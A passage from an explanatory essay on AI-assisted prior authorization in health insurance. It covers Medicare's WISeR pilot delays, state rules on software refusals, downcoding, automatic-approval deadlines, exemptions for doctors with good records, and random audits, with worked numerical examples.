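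One patient, a 78-year-old former mailman named Michael Edgerly, needed an injection for severe back pain. The company refused it on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he couldn't drive and cancelled an anniversary cruise. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher who drove two and a half hours to his usual appointment before learning that he needed approval. He had to make the trip again about a month later.

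Even an approval didn't guarantee payment. Medicare requires a tracking number on the bill, and its computers can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. The numbers often arrived days late, and PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that some Arizona doctors with an approval were refused payment because they had no tracking number. Practices reported hundreds of thousands of dollars in delayed payments, according to RISE Health's *New report*.

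A rushed start explains the backlogs better than the companies' pay does, since they earn nothing from a request they leave unanswered or dismiss. CMS launched the pilot about six months after announcing it, and the Arizona company joined a month later than the others. It told CMS that its problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review. The New Jersey company took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which an approve-only rule permits.

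CMS demanded a correction plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its pay. It also postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs* reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Cantwell that excessive delays were unacceptable and that he would work with her office to fix them. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal of the pilot. The temporary funding law that leaves the pilot running expires on December 11.

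### Which rules reach these methods?

The table applies California's ban on software refusals, and some of the other rules, to private insurers who use similar methods.

| What the insurer does | Does California's ban on software reach it? | Another relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a request unanswered | Arguably, as a delay | North Dakota and Nebraska treat a late request as approved |
| Keeps asking for records | Arguably, if software causes the delay | California limits requests to necessary information |
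| Returns a request as incomplete | No, unless the real reason is medical necessity | California requires written notice of what is missing when the plan can't decide in time |
| Finds that the policy excludes the care | No | Washington bars AI from being the sole means of refusal |
| Approves only part | Yes, if the reason is medical necessity | Iowa bars AI alone from downgrading a request |
| Pays for a cheaper service code | Probably not | Illinois will require a person from 2028 |
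| Takes a payment back | Probably, if the reason is medical necessity | Nebraska limits the withdrawal of approvals |
| Approves fewer requests automatically | No | None of the eight state laws compared earlier sets a minimum |

An insurer can meet its deadline and still take weeks by asking for more records. The five-business-day deadline in the California Legislature's text starts only when the insurer has the information it needs. Suppose Ana's insurer asks for her physical therapy notes on the fifth day, and her doctor sends them three days later. Five days after that, the insurer asks for an X-ray report, which also takes three days to arrive. If the insurer then uses its full five days, Ana has waited 21 business days, or more than four weeks.

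The insurer may ask only for what is reasonably necessary, and if it can't decide in time, it must say what information is missing and when it expects to decide. But the section doesn't limit how many times the insurer can ask for more. Requiring the insurer to ask for everything at once, except for questions raised by the new records, would mostly fix this.

California protects patients much better once they are in treatment. An insurer reviewing ongoing care cannot stop it until the insurer has told the treating provider its decision and the provider has agreed to a care plan. A slow insurer therefore keeps paying for that care, while Ana has to wait for her scan.

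Returned and unanswered requests are also hard to count. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in 2025, compared with 14 percent for Medicaid managed care and 18 percent for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Those figures may not include requests that insurers returned without deciding. CMS had not released comprehensive data on WISeR by June, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). Without a count of dismissals, outsiders can't tell whether they were mostly harmless corrections or kept many patients from treatment.

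Partial approvals are easier to detect. Since April, WISeR companies have had to approve the parts of a request that qualify instead of refusing all of it. CMS's example uses two billing codes for skin substitutes, one for the first piece applied to a wound and one for each additional piece. A company may now approve the first code and refuse the second. This helps a patient who would otherwise have received nothing, but the company can be paid for the part it refuses.

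### Paying for a cheaper code

In downcoding, an insurer pays for a simpler service than the one the doctor billed. Suppose a doctor bills $130 for a complex visit and the insurer's software changes it to a routine visit worth $90. The patient has already seen the doctor, so the insurer hasn't refused any care. It has reduced the payment because it disputes how complex the visit was. That probably doesn't count under California's law as a decision to "modify" care based on medical necessity.

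Appealing a downcoded visit may not be worth the expense. If downcoding cuts the payment by $40, and an appeal takes $25 of staff time and succeeds half the time, the practice spends $25 to recover an average of $20. An insurer that downcodes 5,000 such visits saves $200,000 if no practice appeals, even if half of the changes are wrong.

National figures on downcoding are scarce, partly because the federal reports on prior authorization don't cover what happens after treatment. When Cigna announced a policy in 2025 to reduce some payments for complex visits, it said the policy would affect about 3 percent of the doctors in its network. That figure doesn't show how many visits those doctors bill or how many reductions would be mistakes.

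A 2026 Illinois law applies something close to an approve-only rule to these payments. According to Becker's Payer Issues, software may flag a claim, but a person must make or review every decision to downcode it. Insurers may not use an automated process that bypasses the information the biller submitted, downcode based on the diagnosis code alone, or target clinicians who treat complex or chronic patients. The law takes effect in January 2028 and excludes employers' self-funded plans.

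A $5 review would still leave the insurer $35 ahead on each visit, so the rule about diagnosis codes may matter more. A visit for a sore throat is usually simple, but it can be complex if the patient also has a weakened immune system. Software that checks only the diagnosis would miss that.

Under WISeR, exempt doctors don't need advance approval, but Medicare can take back their payments if a later check finds that the treatment wasn't necessary. By then, the doctor has already spent time and supplies on it. A doctor who fears losing the money may decline to treat a doubtful case, and that patient will not appear in any count of refusals.

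### What happened to treatment

The first study of WISeR's effects measured how many treatments patients received, so its results reflect requests that doctors abandoned or never made. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 through June 2026. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent.

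One check on the main result is the use of services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of these services fell 2 percent in the pilot states and rose 5 percent elsewhere. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as the main result, so something besides WISeR may explain a small part of the drop.

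The effect on injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, while the effect on the other services went from 21 to 18 percent. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Barnett as saying that doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system". This would fit the difference between the two groups, because injections are the most common of these services and gave doctors the most chances to learn what the companies wanted.

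But the companies were also repairing their systems, and some patients may have had their injections late. Suppose doctors in the pilot states would normally give 100 injections a quarter, but gave 79 in the first quarter and 91 in the second. If 5 of those 91 had been postponed from the first quarter, only 86 were new, and the effect on new demand had shrunk to a 14 percent reduction, not 9 percent.

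Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. If most of it was wasteful, the pilot is working as intended, though it adds some paperwork. If doctors are mainly learning to write better requests, Medicare may pay for nearly the same treatments and also for reviewing them.

### Deadlines and automatic approval

Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* explains that, since January 2026, a federal rule has required many insurers to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven calendar days. WISeR's three-day target is shorter, but it did little for patients when the companies missed it. Edgerly still had to wait for his injection, even though CMS could cut the companies' pay for missing the target.

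North Dakota and Nebraska treat a request as approved if the decision is late, which helps the patient directly. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the software referred 300 to reviewers, who approved 60 percent. Suppose the reviewers miss the deadline on 50 of those 300. Approving all 50 grants 30 requests that qualify and 20 that don't. If each unnecessary scan does $1,000 of harm, the rule does $20,000 of harm. The rule is still worthwhile if the extra wait would have harmed the other 30 patients by more than about $670 each.

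An automatic approval rule also gives the insurer a reason to hire enough reviewers, which may matter more than the approvals. But the insurer can avoid automatic approvals more cheaply by refusing doubtful requests just before the deadline. A physician who would have read Ana's records on the eighth day might refuse her request on the seventh without reading them. The rule works better if the insurer must also show that reviewers had time to read the files, and if it can't reset the deadline by repeatedly requesting records.

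### Exempting doctors with good records

An insurer can also exempt doctors from seeking approval if their requests nearly always succeed. The first WISeR exemptions began in July 2026. To qualify, a doctor needs at least 10 requests in the assessment period and an approval rate of at least 90 percent. The company may lower the required rate but not raise it. Exemptions last at least a year.

With only 10 requests, chance plays a large part. If 95 percent of a doctor's requests qualify and the reviewers make no mistakes, she has about a 91 percent chance of getting at least nine approvals. If only 80 percent qualify, she has about a 38 percent chance. With 100 requests, the chance of getting at least 90 approvals would be about 99 percent for the first doctor and less than 1 percent for the second. But raising the minimum to 100 requests would exclude most small practices, including careful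 ones.

Texas has had a similar law for private insurers since 2021, but doctors must qualify separately for each service. By 2023 only about 3 percent of doctors there had qualified, partly because many didn't make enough requests for any one service. CMS avoids some of this problem by adding up a doctor's requests across all the WISeR services.

The WISeR companies have a reason to be strict, since they earn nothing by reviewing an exempt doctor's requests. A company that refuses two of a doctor's ten requests earns a payment for each refusal that stands and also keeps her below the 90 percent approval rate needed for exemption. CMS could remove this conflict by deciding exemptions itself and counting successful resubmissions as approvals.

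### Writing for the criteria

American doctors complete an average of 40 prior authorization requests a week, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny*. With that much practice, they and their staff soon learn which facts lead to approval. WISeR companies must also publish their clinical criteria and explain their refusals.

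Much of this adaptation is useful. If Ana's doctor forgot to mention that she had tried physical therapy, adding it makes the request more accurate. Doctors may also change the treatment itself, prescribing physical therapy first because the criteria require it. Insurers often intend this, though some patients will spend six weeks on exercises that were unlikely to help.

Doctors can also describe the same facts differently, emphasizing the symptoms that count and leaving out those that don't. Some go as far as dishonesty. *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (Wynia et al., 2000) reports a survey of American doctors in which 39 percent said that in the past year they had at least sometimes tried to help a patient get coverage by exaggerating the patient's condition, changing a billing diagnosis or reporting symptoms the patient didn't have. The survey is old, but the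 incentive remains. Such doctors may believe, sometimes rightly, that they are correcting an insurer's mistake.

An approve-only system is especially vulnerable to exaggeration. If a doctor overstates Ana's symptoms and the software approves the scan, no person checks the request. If the doctor describes her symptoms accurately and the software refers the case to a human reviewer, Ana has to wait and may be refused. The system rewards doctors who write best for the software, whether or not their patients need the care most.

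### When both sides use AI

Software now writes requests as well as reviewing them. *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review* (2026), by Michelle Mello and colleagues, describes insurers and health care providers adopting AI against each other, and warns that it could worsen the faults of a process that already works badly. Stateline's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes similar tools for patients, such as Counterforce Health, which drafts an appeal using a patient's refusal letter and insurance policy.

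The biggest effect may be on the time it takes to make a request. If software cuts each request from 20 minutes to 5, someone who makes 40 a week would spend a little over 3 hours on them instead of more than 13. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the burdens of approval and appeal themselves keep people from care, and that older patients are often the least able to deal with them. Software that makes well-written requests quick to prepare should help those patients most.

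Tools that draft appeals will probably also help people whose requests don't qualify. When an appeal takes three hours, a doctor probably saves it for patients with a strong case, so the insurer can treat the effort as some evidence that the request is justified. That evidence disappears if every refusal is met with a polished appeal within minutes. Insurers could respond by asking for more records or approving fewer requests automatically, which would bring back some of the delay that automation had removed.

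An insurer can protect itself better by checking records that the applicant didn't write for the request. If the applicant writes that Ana had six weeks of physical therapy, the insurer can look for the therapist's bills. A missing bill doesn't prove dishonesty, since Ana may have paid for the sessions herself, so the insurer should ask about it rather than automatically refuse the request.

### Auditing approvals

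Random audits let an insurer keep approving requests quickly while checking some of them. They should be random because doctors can learn to avoid fixed triggers, just as they learn the criteria for approval. Canada's immigration department similarly sends some approvable visa files to officers.

How well an audit deters false requests depends on the penalty. Let *g* be what a doctor gains from a wrongful approval, *q* the chance of an audit that detects it, and *P* the penalty on top of repaying the money. The expected profit is *g* − *q* × (*g* + *P*), so cheating stops being profitable when *q* reaches *g* / (*g* + *P*). If an unnecessary injection earns a doctor $300 and the insurer audits 1 in 20, repayment alone leaves an average profit of $285. A penalty of $5,700 would eliminate that profit.

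WISeR's checks on exempt doctors cover few of a busy practice's claims. The company may request records for no more than 10 claims per doctor each year, though it may also use other reasonable checks that it discloses. Suppose an exempt doctor gives 200 injections, of which 20 are unnecessary. A random sample of 10 has about a two in three chance of including at least one of the 20, but on average it includes only one. If it found one, Medicare would recover that payment but not the other 19. The doctor might also lose her exemption, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

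A $5,700 penalty would be unfair to a doctor who made an honest mistake or disagreed with the reviewer about a difficult case. For ordinary errors, an insurer could instead take back the payment and audit more of that doctor's approvals the following year, and reserve large penalties for statements she knew were false. An honest doctor would then lose some time and an occasional payment, but her patients would still get approvals without waiting.
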